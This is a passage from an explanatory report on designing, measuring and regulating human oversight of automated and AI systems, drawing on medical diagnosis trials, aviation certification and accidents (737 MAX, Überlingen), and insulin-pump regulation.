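The group behind the trial in Pakistan has since tested a remedy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training. All diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

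The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show which one helped. Because the traffic light was also a second opinion, the physicians may have learned from it which answers to distrust without becoming better at checking them.

That would still be useful, but it depends on the three models not making the same mistake. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted, yet miss one that language models tend to make. For payments, the purchase order would be a more independent basis for the traffic light.

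A plain warning may help too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students played clinicians who had to detect a fictitious disease from the colours of cells. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them adopt less of its bias. The task was much simpler than a real diagnosis, and the effect may wear off as people get used to the warning.

### Green's objection to human oversight

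Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, objects to making human oversight the main protection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for harm to front-line staff. Overseers also often lack time because they have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to Green's comments summarised in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

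Defenders of *meaningful human control* reply that a badly designed job is not a reason to give up on oversight. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, in debates about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that formal authority over a system is not enough. People must understand how it reaches decisions, have working means to intervene and be traceably responsible for the outcome. The interface must suit human abilities, and corrections must take effect. On this view, a clerk who has two seconds per payment and no access to the invoice does not have meaningful control, even if the job description says otherwise.

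The experiments support Green's first point for people who only approve or reject an AI's answer. The Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts surged in 2020, illustrates the second. An independent check of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez summarises, found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses in hundreds of US hospitals had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see that pattern. However, this does not prove that hospitals skipped testing *because* staff were there to check.

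There is less evidence on blame. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. It is too early to know whether courts will hold doctors, hospitals or vendors responsible.

The defenders can point to the traffic-light trial and to the Swedish mammography trial, in which radiologists working with AI found more cancers with fewer readings. Both trials show that the design of the work affects how well people and AI perform together. But the participants in both were specialists who could examine the original evidence. Liu and Xu acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, so a company can easily claim to have it.

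Green and the defenders of human oversight disagree less than they appear to. Green accepts that better design may improve oversight. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, he wants them to show evidence that their proposed oversight works and to obtain public approval. Defenders who believe that oversight can work should be able to accept the demand for evidence. Until a company has such evidence, it should calculate its possible losses on the assumption that its overseer will prevent none of them.

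### Judging an overseer's post

The most direct test is to plant known errors and count how many the overseer catches. Suppose a clerk checks 180 payments a day, and the company adds one planted error a day for 20 working days. If the clerk catches 16 of the 20, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could be from 56 to 94 per cent. If five clerks tested this way catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the range for the team narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent.

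Planting more errors would make the figure more precise but could distort it, because people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Bainbridge also warned against raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting it. The company can reduce the risk of distrust by telling clerks that it plants errors and identifying each one afterwards. Some of the planted errors should be alerts that fail to appear, since the mammography readers did badly on cancers that the AI had not flagged.

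For real cases, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose a reviewer first decides 160 of 200 cases correctly. After seeing the AI's answers, the reviewer corrects 20 mistakes but changes 10 right decisions to wrong ones. The final score of 170 looks like a success, and without the full record nobody would know about the 10 new mistakes.

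The company should also compare the final decisions with the AI's own. If the AI alone would have been right in 180 cases, the reviewer made the overall result worse. This can happen in practice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76 per cent on complex written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. A reviewer may still be worth having if the errors they prevent are much more serious than the ones they add.

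Measuring response time requires unannounced drills, including some at night and during holidays. Timing should start when the fault begins and stop when the work is running correctly again, with each step timed separately. Cao, Zhou and colleagues found in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* that the lack of standard measures makes driving studies hard to combine. A company that changes its definition of response time between drills will have the same problem with its own results. It should compare its slowest response times, rather than the average, with the time a fault takes to cause harm.

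To judge workload, the company can record how long requests wait and whether clerks catch a smaller share of planted errors as a shift goes on. If they catch 80 per cent in their first half-hour and 50 per cent in their third, shorter turns at the screen would probably help more than further training.

Manual practice should be part of the job. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Clerks could process ten invoices by hand each week and a full wage run every quarter. No simulator can reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so trainers should also set unfamiliar problems and teach general ways of solving them.

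Measuring unaided skill takes more data than many teams have. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 76 each over the whole six months. A hospital can therefore check a department this way, but to check an individual doctor it would need a set of test cases with known answers.

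## Getting it approved and keeping it safe in aviation

An aircraft maker must convince a regulator that its aircraft is safe before passengers board, whereas a company can decide for itself how well its clerks must be able to take over from a payment agent. The aircraft maker's evidence must cover what it expects the pilots to do. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Neither has finished its rules for AI, so applicants rely on ordinary aviation law, draft guidance and conditions agreed for each project.

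### From intended function to updates

Engineers from GE companies worked through a hypothetical case for the FAA. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that steers an aircraft along the runway centre line after touchdown. It could serve as a backup when the pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

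The applicant first states the *intended function*. Three cameras, on the nose and the two wings, each feed a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. The flight management system combines the estimates and sends steering instructions to the autopilot. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests also asking what the system should not be used for.

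The next step is to define the operating domain, which depends on the test results. The networks learned from simulated images of one runway. A network trained only on morning images had an error score 45 times higher at night than in the morning. One trained on all conditions did much better, but its night error score was still four to six times its daytime scores. Based on these figures, an applicant should exclude night landings or find better data.

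The applicant then rates how severe each failure would be. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. A "major" failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 hours. Paul and colleagues rate both a loss of steering and wrong steering as catastrophic, which leads to design assurance level A, the strictest. The rating is the same whether or not a pilot can override the system.

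Testing alone cannot supply evidence that strong. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors on its 26,396 test images, we could only conclude, by the usual statistical rule, that its error rate was below about 1 in 8,800 images. Ordinary software checks do not help much either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that one test case can exercise every part of a neural network, so a measure that exposes untested code in normal software reveals almost nothing. EASA therefore wants *learning assurance*, evidence that the training data were suitable and that the network copes with cases it has not seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, report that EASA would at first accept no machine-learning component that needs level A or B. Under that policy, the runway system could not be approved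 in Europe.

A filter in front of each network rejects unfamiliar images. This prevents some wrong steering but can cause a loss of steering, which is just as severe. The aircraft has to be fail-operational at that moment, meaning it must keep working after a failure, so the applicant must also provide another way to steer it.

The pilot is one candidate to intervene. An aircraft rolling at 60 m/s and pointing 3 degrees off the centre line drifts sideways at 3.1 m/s. On a runway 45 metres wide, it reaches the edge in about seven seconds, or sooner if its wheels are far apart. A pilot with hands on the controls might correct that, but one who has to look up, understand an alert and take hold of the controls might not. In its paper, EASA asks whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. A simulator trial with unwarned pilots would be the obvious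 way to find out.

After approval, the operator and the maker must watch for worsening performance, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour. They must also recognise what counts as a change. Paul and colleagues say that updating or recalibrating a sensor can make images unlike those the network was trained on, so replacing a camera may need more than a routine maintenance check. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that moving the same network to different hardware requires analysing which evidence still holds.

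### Who decides and who can override

EASA classifies AI by how much authority people hand over to it. The sublevels below follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper. The runway examples are illustrative.

| Level | Who decides | Who can override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person, who does not interact with the AI | Nothing to override | Software sorts runway images for later study |
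| 1A, 1B | A person, whom the AI helps to perceive (1A) or to choose (1B) | The person can ignore the AI | A display shows the distance to the centre line or suggests a correction |
| 2A, 2B | The AI selects and carries out actions, for the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | The person, at any moment | The system steers while the pilot watches |
| 3A | The AI | A person at a distance, who steps in when alerted | The system lands a cargo aircraft and alerts an operator on the ground |
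| 3B | The AI | Nobody | The system lands the aircraft with no operator |

At level 2, a person supervises the AI continuously and can override it on their own initiative. At level 3A, the person waits for an alert, so any fault the system doesn't detect goes uncorrected. In the case of the aircraft drifting off the runway, the radio link to an operator on the ground would also use up part of the seven seconds. Level 3A is therefore better suited to slower decisions, such as choosing another airport, than to steering.

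EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI levels 1 and 2. EASA's summary of its framework calls for a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It adds that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. Applicants should be able to explain how each of these works and who remains responsible when the automation is advanced.

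Level 3 appears only in Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, from June 2026. According to the blog post, the paper offers two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under *remote oversight*, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. Under *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system monitors it in place of a person. EASA intends both kinds to satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

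That is plausible for remote oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override, but not that one be present. On that reading, delegated oversight falls short, because at level 3B no human can override anything. A good monitor may still be safer than a remote operator with seven seconds to act. That is a reason to change the requirement or make an exception, and arguing for either openly would be clearer than calling the monitor human oversight.

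The concept paper also includes a *net safety benefit*, under which the maker of an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so the runway system would not qualify even if it saved many aircraft.

### What is law and what is proposed

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that certain future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. This duty falls on those who write the aviation rules. Aircraft makers will meet the requirements on override and stopping through those rules, and the phrase "taken into account" leaves the rule-writers room to adapt the requirements. An aircraft maker therefore cannot use the Act's postponed date of August 2028 for AI in regulated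 products to work out when its own duties will begin.

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing rules on aircraft safety | Law, and they apply to equipment with AI in it |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Law, addressed to the makers of aviation rules |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
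| FAA roadmap of 2024 | Strategy |
| FAA-sponsored reports of 2026 | Research |

EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems that covers the aviation areas named in Article 108 and lays the groundwork for others. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

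The drafts can affect applicants before then. In the previous issue of its concept paper, EASA explains that the guidance is not definitive, but that the agency may refer to it in the conditions for a particular project. Pilots are also trying to influence the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, wants human operators to remain the sole decision-making authority, as Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports.

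### How the FAA differs

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, relies on existing aviation rules except where they prove inadequate. It separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The maker of a learned system can collect data in flight and train a better version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use, which limits how often the maker can update the system.

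A system that keeps learning in use can change from day to day, so nobody can check each version in advance. Assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and suggests it may need new regulations, such as requirements for active monitoring or repeated certification. A maker who wants approval soon should freeze the system so that it no longer learns in use.

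The FAA also objects to describing AI as a colleague. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot, because a pilot who thinks of it as one may expect it to fail as a person would, and because responsibility belongs to the designer. EASA, by contrast, uses the term "human-AI teaming" for level 2B. The FAA's caution seems right for emergencies, when a pilot has to know which inputs the system uses and what it does when they fail, and can't learn either from the word "teammate".

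Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. An early American case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. It only advises the pilot, so its failure would have minor consequences. The FAA and Collins agreed in a project document what evidence would be enough. This approach gives regulators practical experience, but other companies cannot be sure that the same evidence will satisfy the FAA. The roadmap acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption.

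The runway study tests a possible general method for approving software that existing standards do not suit. It bases its safety argument on three *overarching properties*, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to those standards. *Intent* means the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. *Correctness* means the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm. The engineers support each property with premises, and each premise with evidence.

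Innocuity is especially hard to show for a neural network, because its makers cannot list everything it has learned. The argument also depends on premises that are weaker than they look. For example, three cameras protect against one dirty lens, but if their networks had the same training, all three may misjudge the same wet runway at night. Paul and colleagues say that their list of failures is incomplete and that the method needs more work. For now, the method is mainly useful for making applicants write down assumptions that a regulator can challenge.

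Another FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assessed methods including run-time assurance and recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes. Neither report sets policy, and the FAA appears not to have issued any binding rule specific to AI in aircraft since the roadmap. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA announced regular leadership reviews of certification and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

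### The 737 MAX and the assumed pilot

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show what can happen when nobody challenges an assumption about the pilot in the safety case. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The system involved, MCAS, was conventional software. When it calculated that the nose was too high, it pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

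MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, that sensor gave a false reading. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees a second. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released them. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. MCAS limited the size of each command but not the total, the same weakness as a payment agent that only has a cap on each payment.

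Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", less severe than hazardous or catastrophic, which made it acceptable to rely on a single sensor. The rating was supported by Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within a few seconds. A pilot who reacts in three seconds faces about 0.8 degrees of unwanted movement, while one who takes ten faces the full 2.5. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

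The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had also left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots who faced the real fault had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash.

An override should leave people the tools they need to recover. Pilots could stop MCAS with switches that turned off the electric stabiliser controls, but these also disabled the pilots' own electric control. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault, used the switches and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used them too, but at high speed the forces on the tail made the manual wheel too hard to turn. When the crew restored electric control, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

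The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020 with several changes. MCAS now compares the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the sensors show a high angle, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. They must also train for the failure in a simulator. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which one is wrong, but that is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A system that has to keep working, such as the runway steering, needs a third source.

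A US law of December 2020 also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. By then, the FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX aircraft. It did not fully restore that authority until July 2026, after an eight-month review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026).

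### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that detects other aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
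|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend again |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller was working alone at two workstations, maintenance had disabled a visual collision warning, and TCAS did not transmit its instructions to him.

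German investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the TCAS instruction, but also that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. A similar conflict between a controller's instructions and TCAS had nearly caused a collision over Japan in 2001.

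In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. A later version of TCAS is better at reversing its orders when one aircraft fails to comply. The FAA's roadmap notes that ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, uses risk models developed through machine learning, so pilots may eventually have to follow a learned system's orders over a controller's.

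### Who should have priority

TCAS should have priority over the controller because it has fresher data and can coordinate both aircraft in the few seconds left. Its authority is also narrow, since it orders only a brief change of height. As with Auto GCAS, the automatic pull-up system for fighter aircraft, waiting for a person to decide would probably use up the time left to prevent a collision.

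MCAS also acted quickly, but it relied on a single sensor and could not distinguish a real danger from a false one. The pilots could compare instruments and feel what the aircraft was doing. Their repeated corrections were evidence of a fault, but the software reset and activated again after each one. When a person opposes an automatic command and the machine has no independent confirmation that the command is right, the machine should disengage and stay off until the person re-engages it.

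At Überlingen, each crew obeyed an instruction it had reason to trust. The pilots' demand to remain the sole decision-makers is hard to reconcile with the TCAS rule if it means judging every order as it arrives. It is easier to accept if it means that people decide in advance who has priority and everyone involved knows what was decided.

On the runway, the pilot could disconnect the automatic steering by pushing the rudder pedals, and it would stay off until the pilot switched it back on. At level 3B there is no pilot to push the pedals, so the monitor needs an independent source of evidence, such as a radio beam along the centre line.

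## Getting it approved and keeping it safe in medicine

Automated insulin delivery devices adjust the user's insulin supply every few minutes without anyone approving each dose, often with nobody watching because the user is asleep. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin can make them seriously ill within hours, and too much can make them pass out even sooner.

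### Sensor, algorithm and pump

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. An algorithm forecasts the glucose level and calculates a dose of insulin, which a pump delivers under the skin. Part of the insulin is *basal*, a slow background supply. The rest comes as a *bolus*, a single larger dose, usually for a meal. Most systems adjust the basal supply automatically but still rely on the user to announce meals.

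Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ, which US regulators authorised in December 2019, forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead. It reduces or stops basal insulin when it predicts low glucose. When it predicts a level above 180 mg/dL, the top of the usual target range, it can give a correction bolus at most once an hour. Each bolus is 60 per cent of the calculated dose, up to 6 units.

Suppose one unit lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL. Six units would lower it by 300, so a ceiling meant for people who need a lot of insulin hardly protects this user. The 60 per cent rule helps more, but not if the sensor is wrong. If the true level is a steady 110 and the sensor reads 210, a controller aiming for 110 would give:

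**0.6 × (210 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.2 units**

That would take the user from 110 to 50, which is dangerously low. The dose limits therefore depend on an accurate sensor to keep the user safe.

### When the signal stops

The Omnipod 5, a pump worn on the skin, enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to the clearance summary published by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. It then delivers no more than a preset basal rate until a valid reading arrives and full automation resumes. The limited mode is run-time assurance, with the preset rate as the recovery function.

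Twenty minutes is a reasonable wait. If a controller had tripled a basal rate of 1 unit an hour just before the signal failed, and the pump kept to that rate during the wait, the user would get 0.67 units too much, which would lower glucose by about 33 mg/dL. Returning to automation immediately is also easier to accept than in a drone, because insulin acts over hours, so a few switches between two rates make little difference.

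The fallback doesn't correct high glucose, which is sensible for a short outage because low glucose can become dangerous faster than high glucose. A bigger weakness is that the preset rate can go out of date. Suppose a user needed 1 unit an hour two years ago but has since lost weight and now needs 0.6. The algorithm has compensated every day, so nobody has noticed. If the sensor fails for eight hours overnight, the fallback could deliver up to 3.2 units too much, enough to lower glucose by 160 mg/dL. Users and their doctors should check the preset rate regularly, even if the pump rarely uses it.

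The user can override the system at any time. The FDA (2025) clearance for the Omnipod 5 algorithm describes a manual mode that turns the algorithm off. Users can also select an exercise feature that reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. Both require someone who is awake and knows what dose to give instead.

### What the regulator requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three risk classes. A new type of device starts in class III, which has the most demanding approval route. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) placed controllers like Control-IQ in class II. Makers of later controllers can get clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and meets the *special controls* for that type.

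Several of these controls correspond to protective layers. The maker must show by testing that therapy stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails and when it returns. The controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range. It may use only sensors and pumps that the FDA has cleared for this use, unless the agency accepts an alternative. The maker must also trace every hazard to a control and validate that control in the final design.

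The maker also needs clinical data from the kinds of patients who will use the device, a study showing that they can operate it safely, and a training plan for them and their healthcare providers. The controller must record its commands, the pump's confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Three different companies may make the sensor, controller and pump, so they need a plan for who reports adverse events and investigates complaints.

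The order sets no maximum dose and no time limit for a lost signal. Many of its requirements call for whatever is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The EU AI Act similarly doesn't say how quickly a stop must work, but under the FDA order a reviewer sees the maker's figures and can reject them before the product goes on sale.

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers *physiologic closed-loop controllers*, devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment to control it. It requires makers to analyse how patients, sensors and pumps can vary, define a fallback mode for when the loop can no longer work properly, and validate the design against those conditions. It does not set doses, because it has to cover insulin, anaesthesia and ventilation.

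### Four recalls

Recalls show how faults have got past these protections.

| Year | Product | Fault | Why other layers did not catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Medtronic MiniMed 600 series pumps | A broken or missing ring could leave the insulin cartridge loose, so the pump gave too much or too little | The algorithm limits the dose it commands, not the dose that reaches the body |
| 2023 | Omnipod 5 app for Android | If a user changing a bolus typed the decimal point first, the app could ignore it, so .5 became 5 | The error entered through the user's own override |
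| 2024 | Tandem's t:connect app for iPhone | The app kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery | The fallback needs the same battery |
| 2025 | Abbott FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors | Some sensors read too low for long periods | The algorithm, the alarms and the user all rely on the same reading |

Tandem's recall involved 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The pump could deliver insulin without the app, so an analyst who studied only the parts that calculate and deliver doses might have left the app out. A hazard analysis should include anything that shares a battery, network or memory with the device.

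Abbott reported 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that may be linked to the faulty sensors. The count includes people who dose themselves by hand. An automated controller relying on such a sensor would withhold insulin while the user's real glucose climbed, and the display would show the same false reading. This is a common-cause failure, and the remedy is an independent measurement, such as a finger-prick test. The test takes a minute, but users have to suspect a problem before they do one.

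### Soft and hard limits in hospital pumps

Nurses set most hospital infusion pumps themselves, so the limits on these pumps guard against human error. The hospital loads each pump with a library of drugs and doses. A *soft limit* triggers a warning that the nurse can override, while a *hard limit* blocks the dose.

Trbovich, Pinkney and colleagues tested hard and soft limits with 24 nurses in a simulated ward, in *The impact of traditional and smart pump infusion technology on nurse medication administration performance* (2010). When a prescribed dose exceeded a hard limit, 75 per cent of nurses using a pump with limits corrected it, compared with 38 per cent using an ordinary pump. When a dose exceeded only a soft limit, the type of pump made no significant difference. Doctors likewise dismiss most drug-interaction warnings.

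In *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps* (2005), Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues switched the pumps' warnings on and off in alternating periods for heart surgery patients. The warnings did not reduce serious medication errors. There were 2.41 per 100 days of pump use with the warnings on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses bypassed the drug library for about a quarter of infusions, so the pumps could not apply the library's limits to those infusions.

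Hospitals should set hard limits at doses that no patient should receive and use soft limits only for the few cases where a second look often changes the decision. A hard limit that is too tight can delay treatment in an emergency and gives nurses a reason to bypass the pump's drug library. Pumps should record every bypass so the hospital can find out which limits lead nurses to do this.

### Changing an approved device

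A device maker normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so retraining a model to correct drift would be slow. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA approves specified future changes along with the original device. The maker can then make those changes without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the final text covers AI in general, not only machine learning.

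The plan has three parts, as described by Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*: the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For a model that warns of low glucose, the plan might work like this:

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retrain on newer data, and the new version passes every test in the plan | Release without a new submission |
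| Retrain, and the new version fails a test | Do not release |
| Accept readings from another sensor that the plan describes | Release if it passes the tests for that sensor |
| Offer the model for young children when the FDA cleared it only for adults | New submission |
| Let the model control the pump instead of only warning the user | New submission |

The plan should define exactly what counts as passing its tests. Suppose it requires the model to catch at least 85 per cent of lows, and a retrained version catches 352 of 400, or 88 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval starts just below 85 per cent, so the version passes if the requirement applies to the measured rate and fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. If it caught 704 of 800, the rate would be the same but the interval would start above 85 per cent, and the version would pass under either definition. The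 plan has to settle this in advance because makers may be tempted to choose the looser definition once they have seen the result.

If no retrained version passes, the maker must deal with the drift by restricting the device to conditions where it still works, returning to an earlier version, or withdrawing it. US law generally requires makers to report a correction or removal to the FDA within ten working days if its purpose was to reduce a risk to health. A hospital can act sooner by switching the model off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. A change control plan speeds up the repair only after someone notices that the model needs it.

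### The FDA's other guidance

The FDA's guidance on the whole life of an AI device is less settled. In January 2025, the agency published a draft on what makers should document, from design to monitoring in use, but had not finalised it a year later. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response, but this request created no duty to monitor. For insulin controllers, the FDA can require data collection after sale under the special controls when it considers this necessary.

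Some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device under US law. To qualify for this exemption, the software must, among other things, advise health professionals rather than patients and let those professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise eligible software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

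This exemption relies on doctors to catch the software's mistakes, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that even physicians trained in AI miss some of them. Doctors' ability to review a recommendation is therefore weak evidence that they will review it properly. Hospitals that buy exempt software should test it themselves, since the FDA may not have examined it.

### Two European laws for one device

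In the EU, a device maker must comply with the Medical Device Regulation and, from August 2028, the AI Act. The device regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example of its highest risk class, so an insulin controller is classified more strictly in the EU than in the US. A *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess the controller before it is sold.

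The AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if the device law requires a third-party assessment and AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it. Not every insulin controller will meet both conditions. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, which may describe some dosing algorithms.

Device makers had hoped for a simpler arrangement. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act so that sector law alone will govern machinery in most respects, but it left medical devices under both laws. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, describes these as parallel requirements.

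Under the amendment, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device makers can set aside an AI Act requirement because device law already gives equal or better protection. By 1 August 2027, it must also publish guidelines on combining the paperwork for the two laws. Makers can already plan a single quality management system for both. The Commission has also proposed a revision of device law that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, would make the device rules the primary framework. A maker designing a pump today therefore can't be sure which parts of the AI Act will apply to the pump in 2028.

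The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health. Tandem's app, which was not AI, shows why that exception matters. Its purpose was convenience, but its failure could switch off a pump. A maker who classified a similar AI feature by its purpose alone would wrongly conclude that it was not a safety component.

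The exemption for unchanged designs already on sale gives makers a reason to delay improvements. But the Act has a counterpart to the FDA's plan, because changes the provider set out in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A maker could write one set of tests for both regulators, though neither has to accept the other's decision.

When the Act's oversight rules apply, the maker of an insulin controller will have to decide what "stop" means. Cutting off all insulin would be wrong for most users. Returning to a preset rate, with an alarm, fits the requirement to halt in a safe state much better.

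### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal law do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its own rules and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A patient confirms their identity and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and health. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the system checks a national pharmacy database and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors.

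The system can renew only about 190 drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, it also cannot renew injectables or drugs for pain or ADHD. The state has since removed two drugs, butalbital (a barbiturate used for headaches) and flecainide (for heart rhythm).

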